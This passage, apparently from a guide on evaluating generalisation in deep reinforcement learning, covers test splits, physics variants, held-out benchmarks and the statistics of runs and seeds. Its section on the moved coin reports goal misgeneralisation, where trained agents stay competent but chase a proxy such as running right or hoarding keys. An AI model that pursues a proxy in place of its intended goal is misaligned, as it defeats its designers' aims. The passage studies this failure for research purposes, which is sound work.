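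Seeds are a poor tool for narrower questions, such as whether a policy copes with wide gaps, because a researcher would have to label thousands of generated levels by gap width or modify the generator. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments that generate some parts and let the researcher set others. One example is Obstacle Tower, a 3D game that generates its floor layouts but lets the researcher control its visual appearance. New layouts are easier to produce than an adjustable physics engine, and of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 vary the starting state, such as the layout, while only 19 vary the rules by which the world moves.

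### Inside the range, new combinations and outside the range

When researchers can set the factors themselves, they can choose from many more splits. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulated world in which friction and gravity can change. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1, so the two never differ from 1 at the same time.

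| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | New combination of familiar values |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | New combination of familiar values |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation in friction |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both |

(Kirk and colleagues also define new combinations geometrically, as points inside the smallest convex shape that contains the training set. Here that shape is a triangle, and both of their examples fall outside it. The definition by familiar values is the one that fits the examples.)

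A policy trained this way has never encountered low friction and low gravity together, so it has had no chance to learn how they interact. Adding even a narrow band of levels where both vary to the training set should make the new combinations easier. A wider training range should also make extrapolation easier, even when the test values still lie outside it.

It also matters whether a factor's values have an order. A new friction value can lie between two old ones, but a new artwork theme can't, because themes have no order. Kirk and colleagues rank the tests roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest: in-between values of an ordered factor, new combinations involving familiar values of an unordered factor, values beyond the range of an ordered factor, and entirely new values of an unordered factor. They see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly. Doing so would need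 something extra, such as experience from related environments, a network structure suited to the change, or the ability to adapt during the episode.

A failure to extrapolate is weak evidence against a method unless another method succeeds on the same test. Researchers should also change one factor at a time before changing several, because if the friction, gravity and artwork are all new, they can't tell which of them caused a low score.

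### Default, random and extreme physics

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reports a large comparison on six simulated control tasks with adjustable physics, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a two-legged robot walk. Each task had three versions. The default version had fixed physics, the random version drew every parameter from an interval around its default at the start of each episode, and the extreme version drew every parameter from just outside that interval. For the walking robot HalfCheetah, friction was 0.8 in the default version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version.

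The plain methods were PPO and A2C, which is also widely used and learns a policy together with estimates of future reward. Packer and colleagues combined each with two techniques meant to improve generalisation. EPOpt runs a batch of episodes in different environments and, after an initial phase, learns only from the worst tenth of the episodes. This should produce a policy that doesn't fail disastrously under any of the conditions. RL² uses a network with memory that carries information from one episode to the next, so the policy can infer the environment's physics.

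Agents trained on one version for 15,000 episodes and were tested on each version for 1,000 episodes. The score was the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres. Packer and colleagues preferred this to the reward because a heavier robot uses more energy, which changes the reward for the same walk.

In the next table, "default" means training and testing on the default version, and "interpolation" means training and testing on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. All figures are averages over the six tasks and five runs.

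| Method | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Without memory | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | Without memory | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Without memory | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Without memory | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| A2C | With memory | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | With memory | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| RL² with A2C | With memory | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
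| RL² with PPO | With memory | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

A2C and PPO without memory differ by 0.1 percentage points on the default version and by 15 on extrapolation, where the spread between runs is only 2 to 3 points. This is another real difference that testing only on the training environment would miss.

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain methods generalised better than the specialised ones, which is right for most of the table, but EPOpt with PPO is a clear exception. It beat plain PPO by about 15 points on interpolation and 11 on extrapolation, and had the best interpolation score. Its gains came from the three tasks with continuous actions, and it did worse than PPO on the others. A2C's lead over EPOpt with PPO on extrapolation is small enough to be chance.

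The other specialised versions mostly failed to learn the task. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2.5% of episodes on the default version, so its low score elsewhere is almost no evidence about whether learning from the worst episodes helps an agent generalise. EPOpt with memory, which the table leaves out, also failed to learn. RL² did badly even though it had the advantage of one practice episode in each test environment before the episode that counted. The ranking might have been different with more training.

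The extreme version pushes every parameter out of its range at once, so the extrapolation score can't show that an agent handles a slippery floor if it fails when the body is also heavy. The score also averages results from agents trained with fixed physics and agents trained with varied physics. Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random one and fail in the extreme one. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the size of the overall drop, which reflects that choice of ranges.

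### The moved coin

Random test levels from the same generator as the training levels share all of its regularities. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so even a million more levels wouldn't distinguish a policy that heads for the coin from one that just runs right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the end of the level by moving the coin. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin in its usual place. In OpenAI's experiments, 16,000 levels had been enough to almost completely close the gap between training levels and new ones, so an ordinary held-out test would probably have revealed little wrong with these agents. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged obstacles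 and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran straight past the coin.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it trained on. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An average return can't distinguish the two, since both score 0, so researchers have counted the outcomes separately. Anyone who tests under changed conditions can do the same with almost no extra work.

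An agent that simply runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their agents collected the visible coin more often than that, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

In a further test, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 episodes in which an agent reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going right, so "run right" describes the behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

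Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. The effect is surprisingly large for such a weak incentive, since an otherwise perfect agent that always ran to the end would lose at most 2% of its return on that training set, or 0.2 points out of 10.

The same arithmetic applies to testing. If 2% of the test levels had moved coins, the agent that ignores coins would still score at least 9.8. Unusual conditions therefore need a separate score, because an average taken mostly over ordinary levels will hide failures on them.

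The 2% figure from CoinRun doesn't apply to every environment. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and these agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In other training runs, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason for the difference is that the coin could be anywhere in the 2% of unusual CoinRun levels, whereas a small region in the maze never puts the cheese far from the corner.

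Changing how often objects appear can be enough to cause the failure. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests.

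To design a test like this, a researcher has to list whatever accompanied reward in training and then break each link in turn. For CoinRun, the list would include the coin's position, the wall next to it and the direction of travel. Nobody can be sure the list is complete, because people found some links, like the one between the paddle and the ball in Pong, only after studying trained agents.

### Could any policy pass the test?

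A low test score counts against a policy only if a better score was possible. To ensure this, Irpan and Song (2019) proposed in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a single policy should be optimal in every training, validation and test environment. In supervised learning this condition usually holds automatically, since a brightened photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. It also holds for the moved coin, because going to the coin is best wherever it is.

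A policy without memory may be unable to handle hidden changes in physics. In many standard robot simulations, the policy observes the positions and speeds of the joints at a single moment. Gravity affects how speeds change over time, so the policy can't infer it from one such observation. If high and low gravity call for different actions, a policy without memory can't choose correctly in both.

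Suppose that half of the levels in the platform game have normal gravity and half have low gravity, and that they look alike. Every level has one gap. Under normal gravity the player needs a long jump to cross it, while under low gravity a long jump ends on spikes and only a short one works. A policy that sees only the current picture, and jumps long with probability $q$ on a new level, has an expected return of

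$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10q + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10(1-q) = 5.$$

The result is 5 for any $q$, so all methods tie on new levels. In training, however, a network can recognise each level by its layout, memorise which jump worked there, and score a perfect 10. The generalisation gap is then 5 points, which looks like severe overfitting even though no policy without memory could have done better on the new levels. Irpan and Song similarly warn that a benchmark that breaks their principle becomes more like a test of memorisation.

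The two main remedies are to include the hidden setting in the observation, for instance by displaying the strength of gravity on the screen, or to give the policy access to its recent history, so that it can make a small hop, see how fast it falls, and choose the right jump. Either makes a return of 10 possible in the example. But both change the set of policies a method can learn, and Irpan and Song point out that this makes approaches hard to compare. If a method with memory beats one without it, the difference may be due entirely to the memory rather than the learning algorithm.

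The principle is stricter than many tests need. In Packer and colleagues' pole-balancing task, the agents didn't observe the pole's length or mass, yet A2C without memory succeeded in 100% of episodes in the random version. Success meant keeping the pole up for 195 of 200 steps, which one cautious policy can do with many different poles even if it isn't the best policy for any of them. For a pass-or-fail score, one policy that can pass in every condition is enough. A researcher who is unsure whether a test provides enough information can train an agent that observes the hidden settings. If that agent does far better than every agent that doesn't observe them, the test probably lacks information the policy needs.

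The principle also does not guarantee that a policy could learn the right behaviour from its training levels. Zhang and colleagues' mazes with random object values satisfy the principle if no two mazes look alike, but nothing an agent learns in training could help it in new mazes.

In a subtler case, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure if the designer wanted lines and a success if the designer wanted yellow things, and the training rewards are equally consistent with both goals. Such a test can show what an agent has learned to pursue, but its result shouldn't count as a score.

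### A method on 164 road junctions

A zero-shot test suits only some claims. A city that wants learned controllers for its traffic lights can train a separate one for each junction, so it needs to know whether the method produces good controllers at most junctions. A test of that claim should hold out environments on which nobody has tuned the method.

Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They noted that papers on traffic signals usually report results for a few selected junctions. They took six controllers from an existing benchmark and evaluated them on 164 junctions modelled on Salt Lake City, training the learning methods from scratch for each one. Four of the controllers used deep reinforcement learning. The other two were a fine-tuned fixed timer and "max pressure", a conventional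 signal-control rule.

The score was the average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed timer, so 1 means no improvement and lower is better. Junction types that are more common in the region counted for more. If $s_i$ is a method's score at junction $i$ and $p_i$ is that junction's weight, the overall score is

$$E = \sum_i p_i s_i.$$

On the single junction used for comparison, a method called IPPO scored 0.84 and looked like one of the better controllers. Over the whole family it came last, scoring 1.7, or 70% more delay than the untuned timer. The fine-tuned timer and max pressure beat all four learning methods. A city that relied on the single-junction score would have bought something worse than its existing timers. Jayawardana and colleagues caution that these results are evidence against judging reinforcement learning by a few junctions, not against using it for traffic lights.

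They found similar changes in standard control tasks. They built 576 variants of cartpole, a pole-balancing task. Four learning methods all had a perfect score on the usual version, but their scores differed across the variants. On simulated obstacle courses for a small drone, PPO and TRPO, an older relative of PPO, did equally well on one course, but PPO scored about 0.75 higher on another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

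The drawback is the amount of training required. Six methods on 164 junctions would need hundreds of training runs even if each method ran only once per junction. Jayawardana and colleagues tried to estimate the overall score from fewer runs in three ways: random sampling with replacement, random sampling without replacement, and clustering. For clustering, they used the k-means algorithm to group junctions with similar properties, trained on only one representative of each group, and gave it the group's combined weight. Clustering generally gave the most accurate and least variable estimates. When they used half the family, about 82 junctions, the estimates were reasonably close to the full result.

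Halving the amount of training helps, but 82 runs per method is still a lot, and that count excludes tuning and repeated runs on the same junction. Clustering also relies on similar environments giving similar scores, which they may not, because deep reinforcement learning is known to be sensitive to small changes. Jayawardana and colleagues recommend publishing the list of selected environments, so that later studies use the same ones, and showing the distribution of scores as well as the average. A method that is slightly better than a consistently mediocre one at most junctions, but terrible at a few, may have the same average.

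### A third set of levels

If researchers use test scores to choose a learning rate, network size or checkpoint, the test levels become part of the tuning.

This inflates the score even when the choice makes no difference. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good and each produces a policy that reaches the coin on 80% of new levels, for a true score of 8. A separate test of 100 episodes for each gives a score with a standard error of

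$$10\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.4.$$

The highest of 20 such scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true score, so the researcher would report about 8.75. A method with only two settings to try would gain far less from luck, so the comparison would be unfair as well as too optimistic.

The solution is a validation set, a third group of levels for making choices. The agent learns on the training levels, and the researcher compares settings on the validation levels and doesn't use the test levels until every choice is final. The tile-coding experiment followed the same principle, tuning methods on some environments and computing their final scores on others.

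Packer and colleagues avoided the test set in a different way, by choosing each method's settings according to its success on the version of the task it had trained on. This leaked no information from the test, but such a rule can discard settings that help on new levels, as with regularisation.

A validation set should require the same kind of generalisation as the test. If the claim is about extrapolation, validating on levels inside the training range will select settings that interpolate well, while using levels from the test range would leak information about the test. One compromise is to validate on levels between the two ranges, for example by training with friction from 0.5 to 1, validating from 0.4 to 0.5 and testing from 0.2 to 0.4.

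### Open, secret and two-layer tests

Even an untouched test set is less useful when the agent's designers know the distribution it was drawn from. Whiteson and colleagues proposed three evaluation methods that differ in how much the designers know about that distribution.

In the open design, the range of environments is public. Designers can draw as many samples from it as they like for tuning, and the evaluator tests the method on fresh samples. Tailoring a method to any single environment doesn't help, because nobody knows which environments the evaluator will draw. Designers can still tailor it to the range as a whole, which is fine if the range matches the conditions the method is meant for.

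The evaluator's choice of test conditions is often only a guess. Someone who builds a test for helicopter controllers may know little about the winds a real helicopter will meet. A method can then do very well in the winds the evaluator assumed and poorly in real ones. Whiteson and colleagues call this uncertainty overfitting, because the method exploits conditions that are known in the test but uncertain in reality.

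The secret design guards against it. Designers get a fixed set of sample environments, and the evaluator draws the test environments from the same hidden range. A method has to work across all the ranges that could plausibly have produced the samples. The evaluator doesn't need to define the range mathematically, provided they can obtain more samples. But someone neutral has to run the test and keep the range secret, which is feasible for a competition, where all entries arrive at about the same time, but much harder for a benchmark that compares methods over many years.

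The two-layer design removes the need for secrecy by making the range itself random. For the helicopter, the evaluator might first draw a climate, such as calm or gusty, and then a series of winds typical of it. The method is tested on a series from each of many climates, and its scores are averaged. Winds from the same climate are related, so an agent can learn about the climate from the first few, which it could not do if each wind were drawn independently from one large range. Whiteson and colleagues think this design could require a prohibitive number of trials.

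| Design | What the designer knows | Overfitting to one environment | Overfitting to an assumed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The whole range | Protected | Not protected |
| Secret | A fixed set of samples | Protected | Protected while the range stays secret |
| Two-layer | All the possible ranges and their probabilities | Protected | Protected if the possible ranges are realistic |

Most public benchmarks with a level generator are closest to the open design, since anyone can download the generator and produce more levels. A fixed list of public test levels gives weaker protection, because designers can tune on the same levels used for scoring.

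The benchmark *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these safeguards. It tests AI coding agents that write a policy as a computer program and improve it by trial and error in 16 environments, including simulated robots, grid mazes and driving tasks. In each environment, the agent can use 128 training episodes and sees detailed feedback from them. A server holds 16 validation cases and 32 held-out cases that the agent cannot access. Once the training episodes are used up, the server runs the saved versions of the program on the validation cases, selects the best, and reports its average return on the held-out cases.

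Neither the coding agent nor the people who run it can choose a version by its held-out score. BipedalWalker, in which a simulated robot walks over uneven ground, may show the benefit of a separate final test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a best score of 271 during its run, but the selected program averaged 248.9 on the held-out cases. Scores typically drop when someone picks the highest-scoring program and tests it again, although with so few cases this drop could also be chance.

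The hidden cases differ only in their starting conditions within the same environment, so the benchmark tests whether a program works on more episodes of a familiar kind. It includes no deliberate extrapolation or changes such as moved coins. The environments are also mostly well-known public ones, and a language model's training data may have included descriptions of them. A good score is therefore evidence that the coding agent can produce a program that works beyond the 128 episodes the agent saw. To support a claim about unfamiliar environments, Wang and colleagues would have to hide whole environments as well.

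## How many runs and test levels does a comparison need?

Suppose method A solves 82% of a team's well-chosen held-out levels and method B solves 80%. A's lead may be real, or it may disappear if the team repeats the experiment. To judge which is more likely, the team needs to know how much the scores vary by chance.

### Four sources of chance

A repeat of the experiment could differ in four ways. A new training seed may produce a better or worse policy. The generator may supply different training levels, perhaps with fewer of the obstacles that matter in the test. It may also supply easier or harder test levels. Within a test episode, enemies may move differently or the policy may sample different actions.

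Suppose a researcher trains a method $n$ times and runs each trained policy for $k$ episodes on each of the same $m$ test levels. If the chance effects are independent and simply add up, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{level}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{nmk}.$$

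The first term comes from differences in skill between the trained policies, whether due to their training seeds or training levels. The second comes from differences in difficulty between test levels, the third from policies that happen to suit particular levels, and the fourth from chance within episodes.

More test levels shrink every term except the first, which only more training runs can reduce. A million test episodes would measure the performance of five trained policies very precisely, but a claim about a method also covers the policies it would produce in further training runs. Only more test levels can reduce the second term. If there are only four hand-made test levels, no number of training runs will show how the method would do on a fifth. If a generator creates fresh test levels for each run, the second term shrinks to $\sigma^2_{\text{level}}/(nm)$.

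Suppose that a method's policies solve 80% of new levels on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. Each policy plays one episode on each of $m$ fresh levels. Each episode either succeeds or fails, so its result has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$, or 40 points. The standard error of the average over $n$ runs is then about $\sqrt{2^2/n + 40^2/(nm)}$ points.

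| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Test episodes in total | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.46 |

Twenty runs with 250 test episodes each give a more precise average than five runs with 100,000 each.

Training takes much more compute than testing. If one training run takes as much compute as $r$ test episodes, about $\sqrt{r} \times 40/2$ test episodes per run give the most precise result for a fixed amount of compute. A CoinRun agent plays roughly 2 million episodes in training, so with $r$ at 2 million the best number is about 28,000, which adds only 1.4% to the compute for the run. 10,000 would be enough, because testing would then contribute only 4% as much variance as the differences between runs.

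### Standard errors for CoinRun

OpenAI's CoinRun experiment had five runs per network for each number of training levels. With 500 training levels, IMPALA-CNN led Nature-CNN by 9.71 points on new levels, and the standard deviations between runs were 1.07 and 0.62. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.07^2 + 0.62^2}{5}} \approx 0.55.$$

A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, over many repeats of the experiment, 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors rises to about 2.4. The interval here runs from about 8.4 to 11.0 points, so five runs were easily enough to establish this lead.

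With 100 training levels, Nature-CNN led by 0.21 points, with a standard error of about 0.98. The interval runs from a 2.6-point lead for Nature-CNN to a 2.2-point lead for IMPALA-CNN. This rules out anything like the 10-point lead at 500 levels, but it doesn't show that the networks are equally good.

More testing would have helped only slightly. Chance in the 10,000 test episodes per run gives each Nature-CNN score at 500 levels a standard deviation of about 0.46, which accounts for over half the variance between its runs. IMPALA-CNN's runs varied mostly for other reasons. Unlimited testing would have reduced the standard error of the difference from 0.55 to about 0.48, while doubling the training runs would have reduced it to 0.39.

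### When all runs share one training set

Each run in that experiment had its own training set, so the spread between runs includes variation from which levels were drawn. For their learning curves on 500 levels, OpenAI's researchers used the same set for all three runs. The spread in those curves therefore shows only how much results vary with the training seed on those 500 levels.

Suppose that training seeds and training sets each contribute a standard deviation of 1 point to the score. The mean of five runs on five different sets has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.63$. If all five runs share one set, the true standard error is $\sqrt{1 + 1/5} \approx 1.10$, but a researcher who calculates it from the spread between runs will get $\sqrt{1/5} \approx 0.45$. The shared-set experiment therefore looks more precise than the first, although it is less precise. With 100 runs on the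 shared set, the calculated error falls to 0.10, while the true error stays at about 1.

The choice of training set affects a comparison of two methods less, because a helpful set will probably help both. But the set may still suit one method better. Procgen's standard protocol trains every method on the same 200 levels, so repeated runs can't reveal whether it does.

A better design draws a new training set for each pair of runs and trains both methods on it. The researcher then averages the differences within pairs, and the standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats the runs of two methods as unpaired, which is right when they share nothing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends pairing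 wherever possible, with separate random seeds for the agent and the environment. A single seed for both is not enough, because a larger network draws more random numbers to set its starting weights. The environment then continues from a different point in the random sequence, so the two methods are run on different levels or from different starting positions.

### False alarms and missed improvements

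The usual number of runs has long been five or fewer. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that so few runs can mislead badly. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the training seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different methods, and a significance test gave $p = 0.0016$, where $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods are the same. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the most lopsided split will nearly always look significant, so the strength of this example depends on how they chose the split.

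Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured the risk of finding a false difference more systematically. They first showed that two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah differed significantly ($p = 0.031$) even though both used the same code for DDPG, a method for continuous control. They then took 42 runs of one method and repeatedly compared two random groups of them. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such comparisons. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, found one in slightly more than 5%.

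The bootstrap did worse with few runs. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores many times, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the averages vary. With five runs per group, its false-positive rate was about 10%, because five scores poorly represent the range of scores a training method might produce. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

Small experiments also miss real improvements. In another comparison, two versions of DDPG averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs each, and Welch's test found no significant difference. If the true difference was as large as the observed one, a one-sided test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs and 19% of the time with ten. A two-sided test, which doesn't assume in advance which method is better, would miss it about two thirds of the time with five runs. When Colas and colleagues did ten runs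 of each version, the difference was significant ($p = 0.0037$).

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed per method:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The factor of 15.7 applies to a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\Delta$. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the formula to reinforcement learning for language models, where it measured $\sigma$ at about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99.

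CoinRun needs far fewer runs because its results vary less from run to run. Given the spread between runs at 500 training levels, 12 runs per network would be enough to detect a 1-point difference, and 48 to detect half a point. At 100 levels, where the networks tied, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 38 runs per network.

The least reliable part of the formula is $\sigma$, which has to be estimated from a pilot experiment. In a simulation by Colas and colleagues, an unlucky but plausible pilot of five runs underestimated the standard deviation by 40%, which would have led a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 were needed. They recommend 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

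Rare failures are even harder to plan for. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of DQN's runs on Puddle World fail badly. The probability of seeing no failures in ten runs is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so most ten-run experiments would overestimate the average and make the method look reliable. Estimating the average accurately took about 30 runs. The guide concludes that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, although CoinRun's 10-point lead is a fair exception.

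Repeating runs of one implementation also doesn't show how much results differ between implementations. Henderson and colleagues tested three published versions of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size, and the versions averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points.

### One trained agent can vary too

Some of the apparent variation between runs arises because a single trained agent scores differently from game to game. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three methods on five Atari games with ten training seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. PPO averaged 209.3 in Breakout with a standard error of 3.2. If that error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the scores of individual games have a standard deviation of about 100 points. A researcher who tested each agent on only ten games would then see averages differ by about 30 points even if all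 the agents were equally good.

The average can also be a score that agents rarely get. A2C's scores in the game Q\*bert had two peaks, and the average of 2,425 fell between them, among the least common results. Clary and colleagues therefore recommend running many test games per agent and plotting all the scores. Running more test games takes little compute compared with training another agent.

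### Intervals for a whole benchmark

Repeating runs is difficult when there are many games, because five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to get more information from a few runs. They used Atari 100k, a set of 26 games on which agents train for only two to three hours of play, and ran five methods 100 times each. They then drew small groups from the 100 runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

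Papers on this benchmark usually reported the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median took 50 to 100 runs to stabilise and was biased when there were few. For the method SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which is over a third of SPR's average improvement on a rival method.

They recommend the interquartile mean instead. This pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. With ten runs on 26 games, it averages the middle 130 of 260 scores. One game with very high scores can't dominate the result, and the interquartile mean varies much less than the median because it averages half the scores. The median depends on only the one or two games in the middle, and wouldn't change if a method scored zero on nearly half of the games.

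They estimate uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game, calculates the interquartile mean of the new sample, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means form the interval. In their tests this worked well with ten runs per game, but intervals from three runs were too narrow. Colas and colleagues advised at least 20 runs for a single environment, whereas here each resample includes runs from 26 games. The games stay fixed, so the interval covers new runs on the same 26 games, not performance on other games.

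The interquartile mean can hide failures when used on a single environment. In the Puddle World example, it would discard the 5% of runs that fail. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes it as most useful across a collection of games where some are trivial and others nearly impossible.

Agarwal and colleagues also proposed the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of method X beats a run of method Y on a randomly chosen game:

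$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(X_j > Y_j),$$

where $M$ is the number of games. To estimate it for one game, the researcher compares every run of X with every run of Y and counts the share that X wins, with ties counting as half. On Procgen, with ten runs per game, several published improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70%. UCB-DrAC's probability of beating PLR, which it had supposedly improved on, was 40 to 50%.

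A figure of 60% means that X wins 60% of the time, not that the claimed improvement has a 60% chance of being real. With enough runs, a researcher could be certain of the 60% figure. The measure ignores how much X wins by, so a comparison also needs an average score.

### Twenty runs under changed rules

Pan (2026), in *TAPE*, argues that tests under changed rules are often underpowered, with too few runs and test tasks to detect real differences reliably. The benchmark is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and the agent has to set every cell to 0. At every step the agent flips one cell, then a hidden rule updates all the cells according to their neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and the test uses 30 that the agent hasn't trained on.

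Pan trained each method with 20 seeds and bootstrapped the results. Plain DQN solved 7.3% of episodes under the training rules and 4.8% (interval 4.6 to 5.0%) under new ones. DQN trained on randomly altered observations solved 8.2% and 5.6%. To bootstrap the drop from training to test, Pan resampled each seed's training and test scores together, which preserves the link between them.

Pan assumes the lack of power and doesn't measure it. His intervals suggest that training seeds weren't the main problem. They imply a standard deviation between seeds of roughly half a percentage point, so five seeds might well have been enough to detect the gain of 0.8 points. In his appendix, he accepts five seeds as enough to show the direction of an effect.

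The choice of rules may matter more. Of the 30 test rules, 22 produce chaotic patterns, which are the hardest to control. The bootstrap over seeds keeps these 30 rules fixed, so the main intervals don't include variation from the choice of rules, although Pan did test five different splits. Too few test episodes also make the estimated success rate imprecise. A planner that knew the rules solved 18.7% of episodes in the main evaluation, but only 2 of 30 in a quick test with one episode per test rule. Two successes in 30 are compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 22%.

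### Equal tuning and fresh seeds

Tuning one method more than another can easily affect scores more than the choice of method does. Henderson and colleagues ran PPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with two network sizes. It averaged 2,790 points with two layers of 64 units and 61 points with layers of 400 and 300 units. Almost any method could beat PPO in a comparison that gave PPO the larger network without checking other sizes.

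*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends trying the same number of settings for every method. If a method with one adjustable number gets six values, a method with two should get six combinations, such as three values of one and two of the other. Each setting should get the same number of runs and training steps. The comparison can still be unfair, because researchers understand their own method best and choose better values for it. To compensate, the guide suggests making an extra effort on the older method.

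The runs used for tuning shouldn't count towards the final result, because luck inflates the best setting's score, just as it does when researchers choose settings on test levels. Researchers usually choose a setting using a few runs, then train it again with fresh seeds and report only the new runs. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but doesn't account for the chance that another setting was better. To include that uncertainty, a researcher can resample the runs of every setting, pick the best setting in each resample and measure how much its score varies.

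Choosing among training seeds is worse, because a seed's advantage doesn't carry over to a new user of the method. Henderson and colleagues found that it wasn't uncommon for papers to report only the best few of several runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best five of ten runs average about 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean. In the earlier example with a spread of 2 points, that would add about 1.5 points to the reported score and make the runs look more consistent.

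The same goes for checkpoints. On Atari 100k, the method CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's evaluation protocol took a maximum over scores. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER with the same protocol, it scored far above CURL's published results, and their evidence strongly favoured DER. A rule fixed in advance, such as Pan's practice of always averaging the last three evaluations, avoids this problem. Someone who needs only one good policy can still pick the best run on validation levels, but the final score then describes that policy and not the method.

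### Adding up scores on different scales

A raw average of scores over several games may depend mostly on their units. Whiteson and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of temperatures, −32 °C with 130 °F, and −10 °C with 100 °F. Averaging the numbers without converting them gives 49 for the first pair and 45 for the second, so the first seems warmer. In Celsius, the averages are about 11.2 and 13.9, so the second is warmer. (The paper mistakenly prints 4 and 7, but the order is the same.) Rewards have the same problem, since a designer can multiply all the rewards in a game by 1,000 without changing which policy is best.

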